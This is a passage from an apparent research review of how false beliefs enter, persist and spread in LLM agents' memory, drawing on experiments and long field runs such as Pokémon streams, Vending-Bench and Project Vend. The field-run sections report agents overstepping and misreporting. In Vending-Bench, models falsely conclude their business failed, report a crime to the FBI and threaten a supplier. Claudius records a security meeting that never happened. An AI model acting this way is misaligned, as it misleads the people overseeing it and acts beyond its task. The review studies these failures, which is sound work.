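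The label made the Claude models more careful, but it also led to many needless escalations, and it did nothing to stop GPT-4o mini or Qwen. This is puzzling because the words "but never verified" had stopped both of them in the earlier test. Kwon suggests that a label doesn't change the confident wording of the sentence beside it, so a model can act on the sentence and disregard the label. That may be right, but the difference in wording was sometimes tiny. In the budget task, GPT-4o mini's wrong approvals stayed at 66% when a label stated that the figure "was never reconciled", but fell to zero with an entry described as never reconciled. Kwon's tests don't isolate what made the difference.

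The instruction to distrust memory worked on every model because Alice's clearance was the only information the agent had, so it had to escalate every time. Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect with a general warning that memory might be unreliable. It roughly halved both unauthorised actions (from 50.3% to 26.2%) and correct ones (from 49.4% to 26.1%). The warning applied equally to every entry, so it couldn't help a model tell which entries were wrong. Labels that specified what each entry could authorise cut unauthorised actions to 5.8% without reducing correct ones.

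Another option is to stop the model from dropping the doubt. In one of Kwon's tests, the standard instruction was to extract "durable facts" that "a later agent can rely on", which encourages the model to leave doubts out. Kwon added an instruction to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. On hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that had been confident to begin with. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, also found that when a model later shortened an entry, source and certainty survived about 15 percentage points more often in labelled fields than in brackets.

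Access to a staff directory restored correct decisions in Kwon's access task. With it, Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama each decided all 30 requests correctly without escalating any, even when the memory entry stated the wrong clearance as fact. But Kwon had made the directory correct and described it to the agent as authoritative. A real directory can be out of date too, and it helps only if the model prefers it to the memory.

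Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, show how that preference can fail. They gave four small Qwen3 models a calendar entry with the right meeting room and an old note with the wrong one. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain old note, but it followed the note every time when they made it look newer than the calendar entry and more plausible in other ways. Dating the note just one day after the calendar entry caused a jump in errors. This could matter for memory products because mem0 tends to add dates. In two cases in Kwon's *FACTWASH* test, it added a date to a remark that mentioned no time. Nobody has tested whether such dates make agents rely on an entry more.

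### Trust in the author or in the wording

In Kwon's access and budget tests, the wording of an entry mattered far more than the source it named. Kwon's experiments don't establish that agents treat their own records as authoritative, as researchers often say they do. Every entry in the access and budget tests reached the agent as memory, but Kwon presented none of them as something the agent had written itself. In a simpler test, Kwon told the model that it had "concluded" a wrong answer, but did not compare this with the same answer from anyone else.

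Kwon's data include an exception even to this. The word-for-word store held messages such as "Alice was promoted to admin last week, so her clearance is admin now", with "user:" in front. Four of the models acted on this unhedged message as they did on a rewritten fact, but Sonnet never granted access based on it. Sonnet must have been responding to something other than how confident the wording was, perhaps the casual tone or the "user:" label showing that it was only a user's message. Yet the words "a user states" had made no difference to Sonnet in the table of framings.

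In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, calling a text a memory did not consistently make models rely on it more. They presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message, with the correct value also in view. The smallest model followed the wrong item 31% of the time when it was called a memory, 62% when it was called a document and 22% when it was called a message. The largest model followed it less than 4% of the time in all three cases, and was not significantly more likely to follow a memory than a document. Claiming an official source also had only a weak effect, much as in Kwon's tests. However, these models are far smaller than those that run most agents, and a text called a memory need not be something the model wrote.

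Three other studies test authorship more directly, and they do find an effect. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a model for the latitude of various cities and then let it reconsider after receiving advice. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when that answer was hidden. When they attributed the first answer to another model, the difference nearly disappeared (33.2% and 31.3%). Seeing the first answer made the model more likely to keep it only when that answer was presented as its own.

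A label alone can have some of this effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate lists of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. All ten rated a list labelled "your own selection" higher than one labelled as another model's, by about 0.4 points on average. Who had actually chosen the list made no difference. But ratings of story ingredients are only weak evidence of how a label would affect a model's reliance on a factual record, such as a stock count.

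In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either the model's own turn or the user's. In 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's turn. Moving the error changed both its apparent speaker and its position in the conversation, and the design can't separate the two effects. Tsui therefore limits the claim to a text's role in the conversation and does not extend it to authorship.

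This distinction matters for agents because a memory file usually comes back as the result of a file command or as part of the opening context, rather than as the model's own turn. If Tsui's result carries over, an agent should be more willing to correct an error in a memory file than one in its current reasoning. The agent in Waites's test mistook its compaction summary for a briefing from the system, so any trust it had in the summary can't have come from believing it had written the text itself.

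The evidence on memory therefore suggests that agents trust notes mainly because they are worded confidently, whoever wrote them. An agent might trust a note more when software labels it as the agent's own, whether or not the model can recognise its own writing. A direct test would give an agent the same wrong note twice, labelled once as its own and once as another agent's, and compare how often it checks the note before acting. None of these studies ran that test.

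## How a recorded error persists, spreads and returns

Once an agent has acted on a false note, correcting the note is not enough. The agent may already have placed orders, sent messages and written further notes, any of which can contain the error or lead the agent back to it.

### Persistence, propagation and error reproduction

An error persists if the false entry stays in memory from one update to the next. It propagates if it affects later actions or other entries. It is reproduced if it shapes the agent's actions and a new entry written from the record of those actions contains it again.

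In the bicycle shop, Monday's entry "81 inner tubes on the shelf" was still in the memory on Tuesday evening, so the error had persisted. It had also propagated, because it led to an order for 19 tubes and a new entry, "Stock will be 100, target met".

Suppose that on Wednesday the owner begins to doubt the 81 and deletes it without counting the tubes. The entry about the target remains, so the agent still orders nothing. If the owner deletes that entry too, the supplier's confirmation of 19 tubes is still in the order history. The agent knows that it always orders enough to reach 100, so it works out that the shelf held 81 tubes on Tuesday and writes that down. The reasoning looks sound but is circular, since the agent ordered 19 tubes only because of the 81 that the owner deleted. A fresh count would have prevented this because the agent would not have had to infer the number.

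An agent can therefore reproduce an error even after someone wipes its whole memory, as long as it can still see what it did. Min and Chen found a different kind of recurrence in compaction summaries, where the model often misread the same task again because the original cause of the error was still there. In reproduction, the agent picks the error up again from what the error led it to do.

### An illustrative model of repeated rewriting

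A simple model shows how much depends on repair. Its numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a memory holds a fixed number of entries, all true at the start, and the agent regularly rewrites all of them. At each rewrite, a true entry becomes false with probability e, and a false entry becomes true again with probability r. If x(n) is the expected share of false entries after n rewrites, then

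x(n+1) = (1 − r) · x(n) + e · (1 − x(n))

The first term covers false entries that escape repair, and the second covers true entries that the rewrite corrupts. Starting from x(0) = 0, this gives

x(n) = e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)^n)

The table shows the false share for e = 0.02, which means that each rewrite preserves 98% of the true entries.

| Chance of repair per rewrite | After 10 rewrites | After 20 | After 50 | In the long run |
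|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 18% | 33% | 64% | 100% |
| r = 0.02 | 17% | 28% | 44% | 50% |
| r = 0.10 | 12% | 15% | 17% | 17% |

Without repair, about 64% of the entries are false after 50 rewrites. With a 10% chance of repair, the share levels off near 17%. In the long run, the share depends only on the ratio of the chance of corruption to the chance of repair, so doubling the chance of repair lowers it as much as halving the chance of corruption.

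This formula covers persistence but not propagation. To add it, suppose that a false entry causes b new false entries per rewrite for as long as it stays in the memory. It stays for 1/r rewrites on average, so it produces

R = b/r

new false entries before its removal. Take r = 0.10, so that a wrong stock count lasts ten rewrites on average. If it leads to another false entry once every twenty rewrites (b = 0.05), R is 0.5. Its descendants have descendants too, and the total comes to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two false entries including the original. If it leads to one every five rewrites (b = 0.2), R is 2. Each generation is then twice the size of the last, and the number of false entries grows until something else limits it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections, with the same threshold at 1. Deleting the original entry late does little in the second case, because its descendants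 are already producing their own.

The model treats entries as independent, although one misreading can corrupt several at once and one fresh count can correct several. It keeps the memory at a fixed size, while real summaries gain and lose entries. It also gives a false delivery address the same weight as a false note about the colour of the shop door. Perhaps most importantly, it assumes that every false entry is equally likely to be corrected, although some keep the agent away from the evidence that would correct them.

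### Agents that imitate their past runs

Some agents store whole past runs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o mini.

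The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience following. It helps when the stored run was right. When it was wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake, and if the new run goes into the store as well, later tasks can retrieve the copy. How much harm this does depends on what the agent stores:

| Runs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
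|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the starting examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent that stored everything ended with 2,125 examples instead of 180, and it succeeded less often. The last row is hard to achieve in normal use, where nobody has the correct answers. Xiong and colleagues used it as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The published version of the study has a much wider gap for network attacks. Ida's seminar slides (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, list 59.9% for storing everything and 85.4% for storing only checked runs.

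To isolate the effect of errors in memory, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When every run was stored, or a language model chose which runs to store, the performance gap between the uncorrected and corrected memory widened as the agent worked through more tasks. This fits the idea that the agent was copying mistakes from runs that had themselves copied earlier mistakes. But some of the widening may have occurred simply because the agent's own runs gradually crowded out the correct examples it had started with.

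Deleting selected records raised success further when the judge was reliable. In what the study calls history-based deletion, the software deletes a record that the agent has retrieved several times if the tasks that used it turned out poorly on average. When the judge used correct answers, success rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the judge was a language model, success fell from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks and from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving, because the model's judgments sometimes led the software to delete good records.

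This method finds a bad record through its effects, so nobody has to work out what is wrong with it. In the published version, Xiong and colleagues describe the outcomes of later tasks as free quality labels for the memory. They also found that some runs that looked correct were misleading as examples, a problem that a check at the time of storage would miss.

### Through the memory and through the conversation

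An assistant's error can also return through the user. If an assistant wrongly says that a trip starts on Thursday, it may store that date, and the user may then ask what to pack for Thursday. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in *When Errors Become Memories*. They planted one false statement in the assistant's third reply in each 15-turn conversation, then continued the conversation in four versions, in which the statement reached only the assistant's memory, only the simulated user, both, or neither. A language model wrote the user's questions, and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, played the assistant.

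When the error took both routes, it appeared in the next reply 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version for Qwen and 64 points more often for OLMo. Twelve turns after the error, the difference was down to 4 and 7 points. But the error often outlasted its appearance in ordinary replies. It could still be in the memory, and a direct question about the fact could still bring it out. The memory route generally had the larger and longer-lasting effect. (Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the false statement had entered the memory, so these figures can't show how often that happens.)

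The error gradually faded in a memory that the model rewrote every turn, but it stayed for the rest of the conversation in a store that kept each exchange as a separate entry. This favours rewriting only if true entries fade more slowly than false ones, which the study can't show because it tracked only the errors.

Xiao and colleagues then tested repairs, using Qwen with the rewritten memory. Just before the third turn after the error, they restored the conversation, the memory or both to an error-free state. Afterwards they asked direct questions and measured how much more often the answers contained the error than in the clean version:

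| Repair | Excess errors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Almost a third of the effect therefore remained after a full repair of the memory. The false statement was still in the conversation, where the assistant could read it and write it into the memory again. Either repair would also be harder for a working agent, because it has no error-free record of the past to restore.

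### Errors that return after a correction

*KEEPER* follows two false claims through the memory of a small agent in a text-based simulated world. According to the memory, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. When the model updated the memory, it corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

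The claim about the pot persisted through several more updates, although the observations kept showing an empty pot. It then became vague and disappeared, without the memory ever recording that the pot was empty. The location claim was correct for a while and then became wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen. This error can't have simply persisted, because the model had already replaced the false claim with the true one. The model may have picked the error up from something else in its input or made it again, but the trajectory doesn't show which.

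The researchers chose this trajectory after the fact, so it shows that such things can happen but not how often. It also shows why counting false entries is a poor measure of a memory, since a model that forgets everything has none. *KEEPER* tested a training method that makes the model's internal representation of the new memory less sensitive to changes in the old one. On unfamiliar tasks in a science simulation, the average score rose from 45.2 to 48.6. The study compared only task scores, so it is unknown whether fewer false claims persisted.

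Agents also repeat mistakes in how to do a task after correcting them. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested agents repeatedly on tasks they had previously got wrong. Of the mistakes that an ordinary agent repaired once, 52.4% stayed repaired at a second encounter and 42.9% through a third. When the agent stored a lesson from the repair, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%. Storing a lesson therefore helps, but about a third of the repaired mistakes still returned by the third encounter.

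### Errors in context that breed errors

In the examples so far, each error spread because someone or something used the wrong number. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that the mere presence of earlier mistakes also makes a model more likely to make new ones. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then altered the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and checked its accuracy at turn 100.

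The models became less accurate as more of their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later steps count as errors. Larger models handled long histories better, but they did not handle histories containing errors any better. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a hundred turns of correct history, yet they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. One explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

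Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This is encouraging because most current agents use reasoning models. However, an agent often has to refer back to its notes because they are its only record of earlier events.

Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated agent failures on more realistic tasks. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated housework) looked similar. In one ALFWorld run, an early memory entry left out which objects the agent had visited. According to the annotation, this "set a precedent for all subsequent memory outputs to ignore key details". The percentages are rough estimates based on reading descriptions of failed runs, and an agent can repeat itself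 for other reasons.

In the running-total task, removing errors from the context helped models that don't reason first avoid further errors. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a setting where a mistake has lasting effects. An agent filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. The researchers stopped it at 319 points where it had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from the same grid, with one of four histories. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished squares were correct at the end. In most cases, these squares included the wrong one.

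| History given to the new model | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the wrong entry visible | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the error and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The model did worse with the rewritten history, which contained the right value, than with the history that kept the error. This may be partly because a model does not go back to a step that its history presents as finished. But that can't fully explain the result, because squares the edit never mentioned accounted for more of the loss (4.1 points) than the falsified square (2.3 points), and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this. The gain from the truthful note is also less impressive than it looks, since most of it was at the square whose answer the note gave away.

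This experiment shows that a visible error can be useful, because it is evidence that something in the world still needs fixing. It doesn't directly retest Sinha and colleagues' finding, because it never compares a history full of errors with an accurate, error-free one. Mismatches between the agent's history and the grid also arise without any tampering. In 393 of 1,074 earlier runs that the agent declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the history recorded as successfully entered.

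In a second test, in AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether the history reported success or failure in making a database entry. Falsely reporting success when the entry was missing cut task completion from 45% to 28%, and falsely reporting failure when it was present cut completion from 49% to 38%. In tasks where the step added a new row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. Any later record could then report the duplicate row accurately, even though it resulted from a false report.

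Keeping a corrected error in the context may even help an agent recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, though, so the earlier experience may not fully explain these rates. Very small models, by contrast, can repeat a call that they have just seen fail. But clearing the context to stop the repetition also discards the diagnosis of what went wrong, according to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026).

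### Beliefs that prevent their own testing

An agent that acts on a false note usually has some chance of discovering the error. If it wrongly believes a road is open, it will find out when it reaches the barrier. But acting on some false notes means staying away from the evidence that would expose them.

Suppose a delivery agent finds a bridge closed and writes "The bridge route is closed". The note is true, and the agent takes the detour from then on. When the bridge reopens three days later, the agent doesn't find out, because it trusts the note and so never tries the bridge or looks up its status. In the rewrite model, this entry has a repair probability of zero. A false note that the bridge is open would last only until the next delivery, when the agent tried to cross. Over time, a memory corrected only through the agent's own actions will therefore collect more false notes about what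 is impossible than about what is possible. Agents that played Pokémon for weeks also formed false beliefs about what was impossible.

In 2001, the organisation researchers Jerker Denrell and James March described this logic in people and firms and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Anyone who repeats what went well and avoids what went badly collects more evidence about the options they repeat. Further trials correct the impression of an option that seemed better than it is, but an option that seemed worse than it is gets no more trials, so the mistaken impression remains.

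This can happen even when every entry is true. Suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, for an average of 24, while the detour always takes 30. If an agent permanently abandons the bridge after its first bad day, there is a 90% chance that it will do so within 22 days. From then on it takes the route that is slower on average, because of an accurate note that the bridge once took an hour.

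Such notes are also hard to detect from their results. History-based deletion would keep the note about the closed bridge because deliveries that take the detour still arrive. The growing record of detours can even make the note look better supported, since someone reading the log would see that the agent never uses the bridge and might reasonably infer that it can't.

Some records discourage an agent from checking again more than others do. In the AppWorld test, agents repeated a step in 53% of runs after a false report that it had succeeded, compared with 10% when it really had succeeded. They must have noticed something in the database, probably when a later step needed the missing entry. The delivery agent gets no such signal, because nothing along the detour depends on whether the bridge is open.

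## Memory designs in long field runs and what happened to false beliefs

Researchers planted many of the errors described so far. Agents that ran in public for days or weeks made errors of their own, some of which lasted for tens of thousands of steps. The memory designs in these runs differ in who writes the memory and when, whether the agent can reopen the raw log, who else reads the memory, and how it is checked, if at all.

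### Claude's notes in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s, the player explores towns, caves and buildings, collects eight badges and then beats a group of champions. The player has to remember routes, clues and items over many hours. In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts to finish the game. At each step, Claude received a screenshot and facts that the software read from the game, such as the name of the current location, and replied with button presses.

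Claude kept two records, a knowledge base and a summary. The knowledge base held notes under headings such as current status and game progress. Claude could edit it at any time, and the software included it in every prompt. Claude wrote a summary whenever the conversation passed a set number of turns. The software then deleted the conversation, and Claude had no tool to reopen it. After each summary, a second model, the critic, reviewed the knowledge base and gave Claude feedback on gaps and contradictions.

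The software inserted the summary as if it were Claude's own first message. Nobody tested the effect of this, but if Tsui's finding about errors in a model's own turn applies here, Claude would have found a mistake in the summary harder to correct than the same mistake in the knowledge base.

### Mt. Moon and the blackout strategy

Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels, lies between the first and second badges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 78 hours to get through it in one run and 69 in the next.

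Claude noted that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern wall, but a viewer reported that Claude tried the wall again every time it saw it, and tended to return to places its notes mentioned often. The delivery agent avoids a bridge because of an old note, but a note that something is impossible doesn't always stop an agent from testing it.

The 69 hours had a different cause. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player blacks out and wakes up at the last Pokémon Center (a kind of hospital) they visited. Claude blacked out inside the cave and concluded that it had woken up on the far side. It recorded Mt. Moon as cleared and deleted all its notes on the cave. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* also reported the deletion. The mistake was somewhat understandable, because the road is called Route 4 on both sides of the cave.

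Claude now looked for a direct road to the next town, Cerulean City, but there wasn't one. When it wandered back into the cave, it assumed it was going backwards and let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, to return to what it thought was the right side. It did this at least eight times in a row and wrote a strategy file for it. Each time, the game returned it to the same Pokémon Center, which Claude had wrongly recorded as lying beyond the cave, so it mistook each return for progress.

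At first the critic made things worse by agreeing that Claude had beaten Mt. Moon. Later it noticed that Claude was moving in a loop, and Claude went through the cave and reached Cerulean City. The critic was probably better at spotting loops than false entries because a loop is visible in the agent's recent actions. To find the false entry, it would have had to work out where Claude was without relying on the notes.

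The run before that had no such rescue, and by the end its knowledge base consisted almost entirely of false statements about Claude's progress and how to continue. Claude kept exploring the southern wall of Cerulean City until the run ended in a reset.

### Gemini's poisoned goals

Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built a similar project for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished the near-identical Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 813 hours. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the project's memory. Every 100 turns a summary replaced the list of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the system compressed the summaries again. Gemini also kept a list of goals. The software recorded the map of explored areas directly from the game, so Gemini could not add a nonexistent wall to it. Every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out mistakes.

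Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. Gemini could then fixate on an impossible goal and keep repeating the same false statement. It once reasoned that entering and leaving a house might make a guard move. It also came up with a blackout strategy, letting its team faint instead of trying to walk out of a place.

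According to the report, context poisoning "can often take a very long time to undo", but it doesn't specify how many hours. One reason is probably that each false statement had several copies, so correcting the summary left the goal uncorrected. When Xiao and colleagues repaired only the memory, this fell short for the same reason.

The second copy of Gemini did not reliably fix the problem, and Google names it as one source of the fixations. It had different instructions from the player but no information of its own.

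Some false beliefs came from outside the record. In the original game, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which the original doesn't contain. Gemini had evidently learned about the tea in training, and it spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard. For a second run, the instructions told Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew. This seems to have prevented several such errors, although Google thinks it may also have kept Gemini from using some useful knowledge.

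### How Claude finished the game

Claude needed another year. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was searching a gang's hideout for an elevator when it announced "I FOUND THE ELEVATOR!" in front of some tables. Another time it mistook a grey wall for the elevator, although it had already seen the real one. The only way forward was left across some arrow-shaped floor tiles, and Claude was stuck there for about 9,000 steps. These errors began when Claude misread the screen, so better notes could not have prevented them, although writing down a wrong guess can keep such an error going.

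In the next large building, Opus 4.5 needed a key card lying on the floor. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account by a close follower of the stream, the model was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It searched for more than 50,000 steps, longer than the whole run up to that point, and then picked up the card on one trip for no apparent reason. It isn't clear whether the notes contained this belief or the model formed it again each time it saw the card.

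*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* concludes that persistence works very well, since Claude repeatedly stumbled on the solution after viewers had declared the run doomed. But it works so well only because the game allows unlimited retries, whereas a shop might not survive waiting weeks for its manager to stumble on an answer.

Opus 4.5 took roughly 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, a late cave where the player must push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.6 got there in about 30,000 steps and then stayed stuck for months. Opus 4.7 solved the cave and finished the game in May 2026.

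There are several candidate explanations:

- **Vision.** *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* mainly credits this, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches clearly. A commenter disagreed about Opus 4.6, which in their view could see the switch but usually dismissed it as decoration.
- **Tools.** Hershey had given Opus 4.7 one tool for zooming in and another for storing screenshots. It could see the switches without zooming.
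- **Notes.** Viewers reported that Opus 4.7 wrote down its boulder solutions well enough to repeat them quickly.
- **Luck.** Opus 4.7 had thrown away an item that would have let its Pokémon dig their way out of caves. Earlier Claudes had often used this ability when they got confused, and lost their progress.

The same commenter recalled that Opus 4.6 had once noted what a switch looked like. The note helped with the next switch puzzles, until the model deleted it while tidying its memory. If the recollection is right, the deletion may have wasted a great deal of time.

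The stored screenshots also helped at least once. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 saw a building labelled "Poké" and decided from its blue roof that it was the shop. Later it saw a building labelled "Mart", looked back at its screenshot of the first building, and concluded that the first was probably the Pokémon Center. The screenshot still showed the label, whereas a written note might have kept only the wrong conclusion.

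Hershey had also removed the critic and some hints, which made the game harder, and let Claude press more buttons in one step, which made it quicker. Nobody ran the older models with the new software, so the step counts of different models are not really comparable.

Better models probably explain most of the progress, since Claude finished with less help than it had at the start. Part of that improvement is in the notes, which the model writes itself. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the memory folders of two models after about 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files and had earned three badges. One of its notes read "B1F y=16 wall CONFIRMED SOLID at ALL x=9-28 (step 14557)". Unlike the note about the eastern wall, this one records which squares Claude had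 tried and when, so a later reader can tell what is still untested.

These folders can't show how much the notes contributed, because everything else about the two models differed too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a test that comes closer, in which models played the card game Slay the Spire with access to a persistent memory folder. The folder improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, so a better model can get more out of the same kind of memory.

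### A note that outweighed the screen

Fable 5, released in June 2026, also finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a hobbyist tested the claim with software that compressed the history every 20 turns and showed the model its own notes at every step. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns, and getting that far cost $65.40.

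In an earlier run, a small local model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then relied on this instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the hobbyist gave up on the run. The false belief prevented its own testing, even though a single successful step would have refuted it. The hobbyist then added an instruction that notes are "your own past guesses, not ground truth". Fable 5 had no such collapse, but the model and the instruction had both changed, so it is unclear which made the difference.

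Fable 5 had other unsupported entries. About 141 turns before the game gave it the relevant item, the model wrote down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. The entry was correct because the model knew the game from its training. Gemini's belief about the tea had the same kind of origin, and the model could not have determined from the game up to then which of the two was true.

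### A delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, gave agents the simpler job of running a simulated vending machine business. The agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock by email and set prices. At each step it received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also store information in a scratchpad, a table of named entries and a database that it could search by meaning. No software summarized the older history, so the agent lost anything from before that window unless it had saved it.

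The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But every model had runs that fell apart, and they usually began in the same way:

1. The agent ordered products and received a confirmation with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the products had arrived. In fact they could arrive later in the day.
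3. It told a second agent, which handled the physical work, to stock the machine. The second agent reported an error because the products weren't there.
4. The agent took the error for a serious failure and began trying to solve a problem that didn't exist.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided to close the business when it only needed to wait for the delivery email. When the daily fee still came out of its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. It answered every reminder to continue by saying that the business was dead.

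The first step resembles hedge loss, since the agent began treating an expected delivery as an actual one, but the change happened in its reasoning and not while it was rewriting a note. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never read them back. The false belief persisted without stored memory because the agent kept repeating it in the conversation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory only once, before the products arrived, and from then on wrongly believed that the supplier had cheated it. Checking again would have corrected this belief. Instead, it wrote to the supplier every day, first threatening legal action in 30 days and eventually in one second.

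One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover from a false belief. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed. At message 1,081 it reread an email and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to stock the machine. It realised that the products had since arrived, got the machine stocked and made some sales.

### Do agents fail when the window is full?

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the collapses happened because the context window filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day the window filled with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that growing input alone can't explain the decline.

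That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it because one model heavily affects the result. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window only on day 111. Without that model, the correlation among the other eight is 0.81. But that correlation doesn't show that full windows cause failures. Each run had a limit of 2,000 messages, so an agent that used more messages per simulated day would fill its window on an earlier day and also have fewer days in which to sell.

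In seven of the nine models, sales stopped between 2 and 51 days after the context window filled. Backlund and Petersson take the long delays as evidence that input length was not the cause. But once the window is full, the agent starts to lose its oldest messages, and that loss could cause a breakdown weeks later. Their abstract therefore goes too far in "suggesting that these breakdowns do not stem from memory limits".

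Better evidence comes from the collapses themselves, which usually started when the agent misread a delivery date, and from a test that varied the size of the context window. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one, and it used its memory tools about equally often in both settings. The test covered only one older model, with five runs per setting.

Newer versions of the test are harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent has tools for notes and reminders and a context window of about 69,000 tokens, which the software trims automatically. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version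 with competing machines.

So current models can run the business for a year and make money, but the balance doesn't show whether they hold fewer false beliefs or just recover from them sooner. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent test with vending machines at several sites, argues more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### A real shop

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic also let a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius kept notes on things like its balance because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

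Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claudius had recalled a conversation about restocking with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist. The next morning, on 1 April, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. When employees objected that it couldn't, it responded with alarm and tried to email Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that someone had made it believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to work.

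The false belief lasted about a day. A second false entry in Claudius's notes, recording a meeting that never happened, seems to have helped end it, but Anthropic wrote that it did not fully understand how Claudius had recovered. An outside check of Claudius's later behavior would have found nothing wrong, even though the invented meeting was now in its notes.

ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* (2026) lists the main problems Andon Labs has met in its simulations and real shops, including a decline in performance as the context window fills. This fits poorly with the abstract of the 2025 paper.

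### Appending until the memory is full

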